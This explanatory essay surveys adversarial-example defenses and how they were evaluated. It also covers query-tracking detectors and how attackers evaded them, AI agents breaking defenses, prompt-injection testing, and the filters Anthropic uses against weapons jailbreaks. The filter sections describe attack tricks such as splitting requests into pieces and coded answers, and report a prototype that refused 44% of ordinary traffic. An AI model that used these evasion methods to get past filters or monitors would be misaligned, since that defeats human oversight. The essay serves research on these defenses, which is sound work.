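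A 2024 defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combined predictions from several layers of a network, which looked at noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the rule for combining predictions masked the gradient. They lowered the defense's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures.

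The first version of their report also had a bug, which let the attack make changes ten times as large as the budget allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found it. The corrected attack still broke the defense, but re-testers evidently also find it easier to overlook mistakes that favor their own conclusion. Tests of language model defenses have the same weakness. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, developers typically test these defenses against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches.

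The shortage of qualified reviewers explains less about Sabre. By 2024, Carlini wrote, hundreds or even thousands of people were capable of breaking such defenses, and spotting the gray-picture mistake takes only arithmetic. Carlini said he had no real idea why this was still happening, but guessed that reviewers did not realize how hard the problem is. Computer scientists asked to review a claimed solution to P versus NP, the field's most famous open question, would get suspicious and call in a specialist, but they would not think to do this for a defense if they saw adversarial robustness as an ordinary engineering problem.

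That guess points to a cause missing from Carlini's 2020 list, which is that new defenses rarely work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers try 100 ideas, only two work, and their evaluations correctly reject four out of five of the rest. About 20 bad defenses still pass, along with the two good ones, so about nine in ten of the defenses that look successful are broken. If reviewers then prefer the highest scores, the broken share may be even larger, since those scores often come from the weakest attacks.

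On these assumptions, naming gradient masking and persuading developers to try adaptive attacks could improve evaluations a good deal and still leave most new defenses broken. For the broken share to fall to half, evaluators would have to wrongly pass only about one bad idea in 50.

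## Would stricter evaluation have changed the outcome?

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that poor evaluation was slowing the field's progress. So many defenses had failed that nobody could judge a new one without an independent test, and researchers could not tell good ideas from bad ones. On this view, the field should have put evaluation first, because a false claim wastes the time of everyone who builds on it.

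Their results support the argument. They ran AutoAttack, the set of attacks later used on the RobustBench leaderboard, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on 25 published CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the five models with the highest reported robust accuracy, along with the 2017 model from Madry's group.

| Rank by reported accuracy | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
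|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.9% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.4% | 21 |
| 17 (Madry's group) | 47.0% | 44.0% | 10 |

Four of the five highest published scores came from models that were less robust than the 2017 model. The exception had trained on extra images, as later record-setting models did. A researcher who chose what to build on by published score would probably have chosen badly. The table doesn't show how many people built on the four weaker models, so the amount of wasted work is unknown.

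### How the tests work

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists sanity checks that any developer can run. A larger perturbation budget should make an attack more successful, and a very large one should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Attacks that follow the gradient should beat attacks that don't on nearly every picture. If doubling the number of steps still helps, the attack stopped too early. Five years after the guide appeared, Sabre failed the check on large budgets, with a score of over 60% on digits at a budget of 0.5.

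Carlini and colleagues warned developers not to follow the list blindly. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a useless defense could pass every check, and Madry's defense, one of the strongest, did not meet them all.

Using the guide well takes judgment, and Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need as little of it as possible. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and, at set points, halve the step if too few recent steps raised the loss, then continue from the best picture so far. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

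The two gradient attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. The usual loss depends on the model's confidence in the correct label. Suppose a model gives a picture scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", which amounts to 87% confidence in "cat". If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, every picture keeps its label, but the computer now rounds the confidence to exactly 100% and the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another:

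$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The predicted label changes when the loss rises above zero. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets particular wrong labels. On one CIFAR-10 model with very large scores, accuracy under attack was 80% with the usual loss and 41% with the new one.

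Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models on several image datasets with AutoAttack, which gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. So about a quarter of the claims were badly wrong, compared with nearly all of them in the re-tests of hand-picked defenses. The true share could be higher, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. It lowered the robust accuracy of a version of k-winners-take-all from 52% to 18.5%, whereas the attack that Tramèr's group tailored to this defense reached 0.16%.

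Other researchers developed ways to test the attack itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) described six ways a gradient attack can go wrong, with an automatic warning for each. One was a programming error in the four most popular attack libraries. An attack might find a picture that fools the model at step 60, continue to step 100, and return the last picture even if the model classifies it correctly. The evaluator would then record a failed attack.

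Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples and checked whether the developers' attack could find them. For each test picture, they kept the defended network but replaced its last layer. They trained the new layer to give one label to slightly altered copies of the picture and another label to copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. This makes each copy at the edge an adversarial example, and an attack that can't find any is too weak to show that the original defense works.

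Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60%, but its developers' attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, partly because a setting let the network change during the attack. After they corrected the setting and ran the attack for more steps, robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defense had a reported robust accuracy of 99% because its developers' attack ignored the detector protecting the classifier. Its robust accuracy fell to below 12% when Zimmermann and colleagues attacked it.

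Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the model's predicted label even when that label was wrong, which corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures.

### What changed once the tests existed

Publishing the guide did not stop the failures. Pintor and colleagues write that developers mostly neglected it because it was hard to apply, and cite the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's group broke in 2020 as examples. Some of those developers may have had little chance to use it, since Carlini said the defenses came from the previous two years. But Croce and Hein found that developers who tried to follow the guide could still get the evaluation wrong. An automatic test is more likely to help such developers, because running it takes much less skill.

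AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, a few months before the CIFAR-10 record plateaued. RobustBench scored the older models with AutoAttack too, so the earlier gains were real by the same standard. The record later rose again under that test, so the stricter evaluation did not end progress.

Stricter evaluation would probably have prevented much of the work that went into false leads, but it would not necessarily have produced a robust classifier.

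Stricter evaluation can show which ideas fail, but researchers still have to think of one that works. By 2020, adversarial training with extra images already led the ranking. The best later results used the same approach and still fell well short of human performance. More people working on it might have reached those results sooner or found a better method, but nothing in the record suggests that poor testing had hidden a good defense.

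Developers can also tune their defenses to a standard test. To keep them from tuning to AutoAttack alone, Croce and colleagues invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks to RobustBench. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2021 critique, reports that simple detectors easily spot the changes AutoAttack makes at a budget of 8/255, and that other existing attacks do better against such detectors. This confirms that AutoAttack is a poor test of detectors, but it doesn't show that the detectors work, since an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it.

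### Did suspicion make reviewers too strict?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the demand for rigor also did harm. They write that after so many failures, reviewers expected a new defense to be almost perfect and to withstand future attacks as well as known ones. Reviewers often suspected, without evidence, that an evaluation was weak, and developers could rarely run enough extra tests during the short review period to satisfy them. As a result, developers had little reason to improve their defenses.

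At least up to 2020, the published scores don't fit the claim that defenses had to be almost perfect to be accepted. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's comparison, 21 had a reported robust accuracy below 60%, and leading conferences had still accepted many papers with scores that low. Reviewers also accepted the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's group broke, and they later accepted Sabre. They may have rejected good work too, but rejected papers are hard to count.

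The complaint is more convincing when it concerns threat models. Carlini, who helped create the suspicion, had made the same complaint in 2020 and would have preferred modest work done well. Eykholt's group describe a defense with a limited aim, a monitor that looks for the many similar queries an attacker sends while searching for an adversarial example. It caught 93 of 100 gradient attacks on an adversarially trained model. An attacker can evade it by sending enough harmless queries in between, but this takes time and money, and the attacker has to guess how many queries the monitor stores.

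Reviewers would reject this monitor if they asked only whether an adaptive attacker can succeed, but they might accept it if they asked how much more effort an attack takes, and they could still insist on measuring that carefully. The 2019 guide limits attackers to the threat model that the developers state, so strict testing does not require a defense to stop every attacker.

### The comparison with cryptography

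The nearly perfect cipher in Carlini's comparison is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. NIST opened a public competition for it in 1997 and chose the winner in 2000, after cryptographers had spent years attacking the candidates. Nobody has proved AES secure. People trust it because skilled attackers have tried and failed to break it, and failed attacks are also the only evidence for most defenses of image classifiers.

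Classifier researchers could have copied some of cryptography's practices. Cryptographers respect work that breaks a candidate design or even a weakened version of it. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length, and attacks on versions with fewer rounds show how much safety margin is left. These partial results give people a reason to keep attacking a design that remains unbroken.

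Ciphers have other advantages that are harder to copy. A cipher's designer can choose almost any way of scrambling the data, as long as the holder of the key can reverse it, and can add rounds to make it safer. A classifier has to agree with people about what is in a picture, and adding computing power has made classifiers more robust only slowly. A cipher also has a secret key. Carlini and colleagues would let a defense keep a secret that is easy to replace and that an attacker can't work out from the model's answers, but a classifier's weights generally don't meet those conditions. Stricter judging could not have produced sound designs like those the AES competition had to choose from.

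In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses that human cryptographers had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from July. Researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

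On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer standards for resisting quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods. The weaknesses probably don't concern AES, because the remedy is to adopt NIST's newer standards, which mainly replace methods for exchanging keys and signing messages.

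The announcement weakens the contrast with cryptography. Years of failed attacks are good evidence of security against the attackers who tried, but a more capable attacker may still succeed. Cryptographers were still in a much better position than developers of image classifiers, because they had already standardized replacements that rest on different mathematics, and nobody has a comparable replacement for adversarial training. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

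### Can AI agents do the testing?

If skilled evaluators are scarce, AI agents might take over some of their work. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench in 2025 to measure how well agents break defenses of image classifiers. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, which it must alter within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten known defenses in short, clear code.

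In the first results from Carlini and colleagues, published in March 2025, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the course defenses but only 13% of the real ones. Sonnet 3.7 broke 54% and 21%, respectively. The final version of the paper added Claude Opus 4, which broke 79% and 30%, and a combination of agents, which broke 87% and 37%.

Agents mostly got stuck on the code. Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defenses into a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. People have the same difficulty. In their 2018 re-test, Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. The agents' attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

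In March 2026, the benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. Models have become much better at programming since Sonnet 3.7, so the 2025 scores probably understate what agents can now do. *Claudini* (2026) gives some evidence of this from attacks on language models. Agents that could read a library of existing attacks, write new ones and test them produced algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier methods. They did much worse without the library, which suggests that they were mainly improving on known ideas. That may be enough for testing defenses, since the attacks in the 2020 re-test needed no new techniques.

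Automated testing has also begun to help with prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that adapts its attacks to each defense. Five of the ten defenses tested almost completely stopped a fixed list of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks got through four of those five.

*APEX* (2026), which presents a newer defense, tried AutoDojo with a different model and found that it did little better than the original attacks. The paper left AutoDojo out of its reported tests and said that a proper evaluation of that setting would need other attack strategies. After an automated attack fails, someone still has to find out whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Cheap agents can therefore relieve much of the shortage of people who break bad defenses, but less of the shortage of people who can tell when a defense is good.

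## Should the field have defended whole systems against realistic attackers?

Stricter tests show whether a defense withstands the attacks that researchers study, but not whether anyone would want to carry out those attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most defense papers studied an abstract game with no link to a specific security problem. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but found no convincing example.

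### What real attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what the altered input still has to do. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter while keeping the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. None of these attackers has to keep people from noticing the change.

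Many defense papers mentioned self-driving cars and stop signs. An attacker could compute a subtle pattern of stickers that makes a car misread the sign, but covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier, works in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some of them over.

An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack and pointed out that many defenses, including early adversarial training, made it easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures.

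Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others here. In Goodfellow's view, it also matters for security whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Developers should therefore estimate how often attackers will appear and weigh the two kinds of accuracy accordingly. If attackers who keep within the budget send a share q of all inputs, a defended model makes fewer errors overall than an undefended one when

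$$q > \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}$$

Here a is accuracy on ordinary pictures and r is robust accuracy; 0 marks the undefended model and 1 the defended one. By RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, the 2017 model from Madry's group was worth using only if attackers sent at least 15% of the pictures. For the 2024 record model, the threshold is about 1.5%. Later progress thus removed most of this objection, at least if all errors are equally bad and attackers stay within the perturbation budget.

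Attackers who ignore the budget are a harder problem. The 2017 method also produced a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit and a narrow margin around it unchanged but altered the background without limit, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture in a random direction also worked well, and took a median of six tries. People can still read the digits in both cases.

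### How phishing pages evade detectors

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had computed gradients. They then studied what attackers do in practice, using a security company's machine learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords.

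A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts then had to check by hand. Most of these pages looked different from anything in the training data. The researchers studied 100 of the evasive pages in detail. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which copies the case from a public catalog of attacks on AI, reports that 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it and 11 stretched it. These pages got past the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system still identified them as phishing.

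The sample could have missed more skilled attackers. It contained only pages the detector classified with low confidence, and an attacker who used gradients well might have made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence. Experts would then never have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might not bother. Contestants had to alter phishing pages to get them past hidden detectors with as few queries as possible. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the winner scored the maximum of 70 with 320 queries, whereas the organizers' testers needed about 5,000 despite knowing something about the system. Another contestant sent 110,222 queries and scored 3. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the teams in first and third place relied only on their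 knowledge of the field.

Simple methods still work on newer systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses, tricked many vision models with rudimentary methods. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda found, in which attackers used language models to produce phishing emails in bulk and hid harmless text in them to get past AI filters.

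Realistic attacks can also be weaker than the ones researchers usually study. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan) tested attacks that a phisher could carry out with few resources and found that they lowered detection by 3% to 10%. Some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks altogether. A developer who considered only attackers with full access to the model would have missed this.

All this evidence concerns the easiest attacks that work now. Attackers have no reason to compute gradients while a blurred logo is enough, but they might start if developers fixed the simpler weaknesses. The evidence is therefore a good guide to what developers should fix first, but a poor basis for predicting how attackers would respond.

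### Was the small budget ever meant as security?

Defenders of the standard test can reply that it was meant as a toy problem, not as a description of a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose small perturbations to be easy to evaluate and hoped that the solution would carry over to other problems. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a tiny change to each color value, so a program can score altered pictures without asking a person. Realistic attacks are harder to score because nobody has a formula for whether, for example, a cropped and blurred logo will still deceive a customer.

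Another argument for the small budget is that robustness to small changes is necessary for the larger goal of withstanding every change that preserves a picture's content. A change that nobody can see preserves the content, so a model that fails on such changes hasn't met that goal. A model that scores 74% against attackers with a budget of 8/255 can't score higher against attackers who may make those changes and others.

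This argument applies to the model but not necessarily to the system around it. A system with a fragile model can still be safe if attackers can't find the inputs that make the model fail, or gain nothing from using them.

The toy problem was also less useful than its creators had hoped. By 2018 adversarial training had given the best results, but the robustness it produced did not seem to carry over to other kinds of changes to the input. Goodfellow still defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might later help security. That is a fair reason to study the problem, but it doesn't justify the papers that presented their results as protection for deployed systems.

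### What the system around a model can do

Eykholt and colleagues object to defending a model in isolation, and they compare attacking a model to guessing a password. A website that locks an account after several wrong passwords can stop someone from guessing without making any password stronger. Its operator can also log activity, slow down suspicious users or block them. In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker can query the model as often as needed and nobody intervenes.

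One of their examples is a 2023 attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, looks up other patients' records to make a forbidden lookup seem normal. The attack was designed for someone who could see inside the detection model and knew some or all of the access log. The log had about 82,500 entries a week, and in the version with partial knowledge the attacker knew 30% of them, or nearly 25,000. A physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 entries. Someone who could obtain the model and the rest of the log would probably work in the IT department, and might be able to bypass the detector entirely.

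Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed four documented attacks from outside the usual academic experiments, three of them carried out by security researchers. In one of these, the email security company Proofpoint had put its model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent many emails, trained a substitute model on the outputs and used it to find messages that the real model would miss. In the fourth attack, two criminals in China fed deepfake images to a facial recognition system and issued fake tax invoices. The attackers in all four cases could try as many inputs as they liked, and better monitoring might have stopped some of them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) draws on the same catalog of cases and looks for ways to remedy each.

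### Catching an attack while it is under way

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea of watching for an attacker's many similar queries. The detector doesn't need to recognize an adversarial example. The paper also described a way to attack such detectors by slightly transforming each query to disguise the similarity.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They trained one model normally and another with adversarial training, then attacked each 100 times with a budget of 8/255. They used a white-box gradient attack and a black-box attack called Square, which tries random changes to square patches. The detector, a version of the 2022 design Blacklight, stored the last 50 queries. The attacker had to obtain a wrong label before the detector raised an alarm.

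| Model's training | Attack | Average queries needed without a detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | White-box gradient | 7 | 59 |
| Adversarial | White-box gradient | 21 | 93 |
| Ordinary | Black-box Square | 63 | 76 |
| Adversarial | Black-box Square | 72 | 87 |

The detector caught far more gradient attacks on the adversarially trained model than on the ordinary one. An attacker could often fool the ordinary model with the first altered picture, before the detector had a similar one to compare it with. Against the more robust model, the attacker had to keep trying, and the second or third attempt usually triggered the detector. Robust training and monitoring therefore worked better together, which weakens the idea that the field had to choose between them.

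The white-box result assumes an unlikely attacker, who can see the model's gradients but has to request them through the monitored service. Eykholt and colleagues concede that a service is unlikely to offer gradients, so the black-box attack's result of 87 of 100 is more realistic.

The experiment's changes to the inputs also probably added up to more than the stated limit of 8/255 over successive rounds. Without a detector, every attack eventually succeeded, even though the adversarially trained model had kept 52% accuracy in a standard test with the same gradient attack and limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how visible an attack is than of how often an attacker would succeed within the limit.

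Eykholt and colleagues then let the attacker send harmless pictures between the altered ones. With gaps of seven harmless rounds, the detector still caught 86 of the 100 gradient attacks on the adversarially trained model, and with gaps of 35 it caught 75. They counted a false alarm on a harmless picture as a win for the attacker. They report that with longer gaps the attacker succeeded almost every time, because the detector no longer stored the earlier queries. The gradient attack took about seven rounds on average, so gaps of 50 would add about 300 harmless queries. If the gaps are too short and the detector raises an alarm, the operator can tighten the limits.

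### What happened when attackers adapted

A detector that remembers queries for longer can defeat this kind of waiting. Blacklight's original design compares each query with those from all users and clears its records about once a day. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years. They reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a way to evade the detector without waiting. When the detector rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one, and can use these rejections to work out how different the queries need to be.

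To see why this helps, consider how a black-box attacker estimates a gradient. The attacker sends n noisy copies of a picture x and observes how the loss changes:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i,\, y)\, u_i$$

Each u is a random noise pattern, and σ is the strength of the noise. The sum gives more weight to patterns that raise the loss, so it points roughly in the direction the attacker wants. Stronger noise makes this estimate of the direction less accurate, but if the noise is too weak, the copies look so alike that the detector rejects them.

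The attacker searches for the weakest noise that the detector will usually accept. If the detector rejects nearly all copies at a strength of 0.02 and accepts them at 0.10, the attacker tries 0.06, then keeps halving the range. The attacker chooses the size of each step toward the wrong label in the same way, and replaces any query that the detector still rejects.

Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tested them on four query-tracking defenses. At least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against nearly every combination of defense and dataset. On CIFAR-10 with Blacklight, the method raised one attack's success rate from 0% to 99%. The modified attack needed about 1,500 queries, compared with 900 for an undefended model. Commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the defense added less than a dollar to the cost. The largest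 increase they found was about $18. At these prices, the 300 harmless queries in the simpler evasion would cost less than 50 cents.

The 2019 detector bans an account instead of rejecting a query, so an attacker needs several accounts. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21, depending on the attack. A service can make new accounts harder to get by checking identities or charging a fee, but banning offers little protection if accounts are free.

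The operator can also make the detector stricter, but it will then wrongly reject more ordinary pictures. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, its false alarm rate on about a million ordinary pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Eykholt's group had found no false alarms on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but a detector that compares each query with a much larger collection has more chances to make a mistake.

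Query tracking went through the same cycle as many defenses of the model itself. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes examining the history of queries more broadly instead of comparing them one pair at a time. That may make attackers work harder, but the earlier failures are a reason to wait for adaptive tests by others before relying on it. Defenders have more options when they protect the whole system, but those options are no easier to evaluate than defenses of the model.

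Eykholt and colleagues knew of Feng's attack but still thought detection was worthwhile, because it slows attackers down and gives the operator time to respond. Feng's experiments show how many extra queries the attacker needed, but they don't include a security team that notices thousands of odd queries and investigates, so how well such a team would do is still unknown.

### Attackers whom the system never sees

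Monitoring can't catch a search that runs on the attacker's own computer. Google's Chrome browser includes a phishing detector that runs on the user's device, and *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* inspected and reverse-engineered versions of it from 2019 to 2023. A phisher could do the same, test as many pages as needed in private, and publish only one that evades the detector. Google can still block the page after someone reports it, but it would see no suspicious queries beforehand to warn it.

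An attacker without a copy of the model can train a substitute. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that this can be done with ordinary, varied queries, which a detector of near-duplicate queries would not flag. Other defenses look for this kind of copying. One forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

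System-level protection works better when attackers get little feedback. The hospital has no reason to show a nurse how suspicious its detector found each lookup. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, so only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. Because the system's decisions draw on several layers and arrive after a delay, a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. An attacker with a copy of one model would still have to get past the other layers.

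### How much is a higher cost worth?

Apruzzese and colleagues treat security as economics, so a defense should make an attack cost more than it is likely to earn. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

The same extra cost can stop one attacker and be trivial for another. Suppose a defense adds one dollar to the cost of each adversarial example. A spammer who needs a new example for each of a million messages would have to pay an extra million dollars and would probably give up. If one example works for all the messages, the spammer pays only one extra dollar, unless the operator notices the first few messages and blocks the rest. An attacker who needs only one success also pays one extra dollar.

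A high detection rate has similar limits. If a monitor catches 93% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can keep opening new accounts will succeed about once every 14 attempts on average. That detection rate may be enough to protect a service that verifies its customers' identities and can absorb an occasional loss, but it would not be enough against a well-funded attacker when one success could kill many people.

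Researchers in adversarial robustness could have protected deployed systems better by starting from plausible attackers and estimating what their attacks would require. Spam filters and phishing detectors face many attackers who want small gains, and their operators can learn from each failure. But if an attacker can search for a working attack in private, or a single failure would be intolerable, the operator still needs a model that rarely fails or a system that stays safe when the model fails.

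## How well have system-level defenses worked for language models?

Because attackers can fool language models, developers surround the models with filters to make the whole system fail less often, and they restrict what AI agents may do so that a failure causes less harm. Filters mainly defend against jailbreaks, and restrictions mainly defend against prompt injection.

### Filters trained from written rules

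*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Both filters are language models retrained for this task.

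Anthropic generates the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow an explanation of household chemicals, for instance, but not advice on purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds many ordinary requests so that the filters learn not to block them. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

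Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even when the graders accepted half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

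Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tried thousands of computer-generated jailbreak prompts on it. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and answering took 23.7% more computation.

That was a static evaluation, in which the attacks could not adjust to the system's responses. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak the system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

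Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas a company can investigate users who keep setting off its filters. On the other hand, a real attacker has more than a week.

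### Does a partial jailbreak count?

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a universal jailbreak, because a method that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap in the protection. Sharma and colleagues reply that a novice needs reliable, detailed help with almost every step of a long process. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, and the process has ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is

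$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. For 20 steps it is about 0.004%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker has no other source of help. Someone who fails at four steps can consult a textbook or a less protected model. An expert who lacks only one step still has a 60% chance of getting it. The filters therefore hinder beginners more than specialists, which fits Anthropic's stated aim but only partly answers Willison's objection.

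Grading the answers was also difficult. Many of the best results in the bounty program came from harmless-sounding rewordings, or from very long answers that happened to contain enough of the points on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers had mostly found weaknesses in the grading rather than the filters. A system also has parts besides the model, and each can have ordinary bugs. In one apparent universal jailbreak, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had raised an alarm.

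### The second version

In the older design, one filter checked only the question and another checked only the answer. Anthropic kept testing it and found that attackers could exploit this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers broke a request into harmless-looking pieces, while others got answers in coded language that seemed innocent unless read with the question.

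These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the score of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this difference worrying because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance even less.

The developers replaced the input filter with one that checks the answer together with the question. It was harder to evade but used 50% more computing than the older pair of filters. They then put a filter that uses less computing in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total. A false alarm at this stage wastes a little computing but does not cause a refusal, so the developers can make the first filter very sensitive.

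In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. It uses the protected model's activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway while it writes. For each token the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

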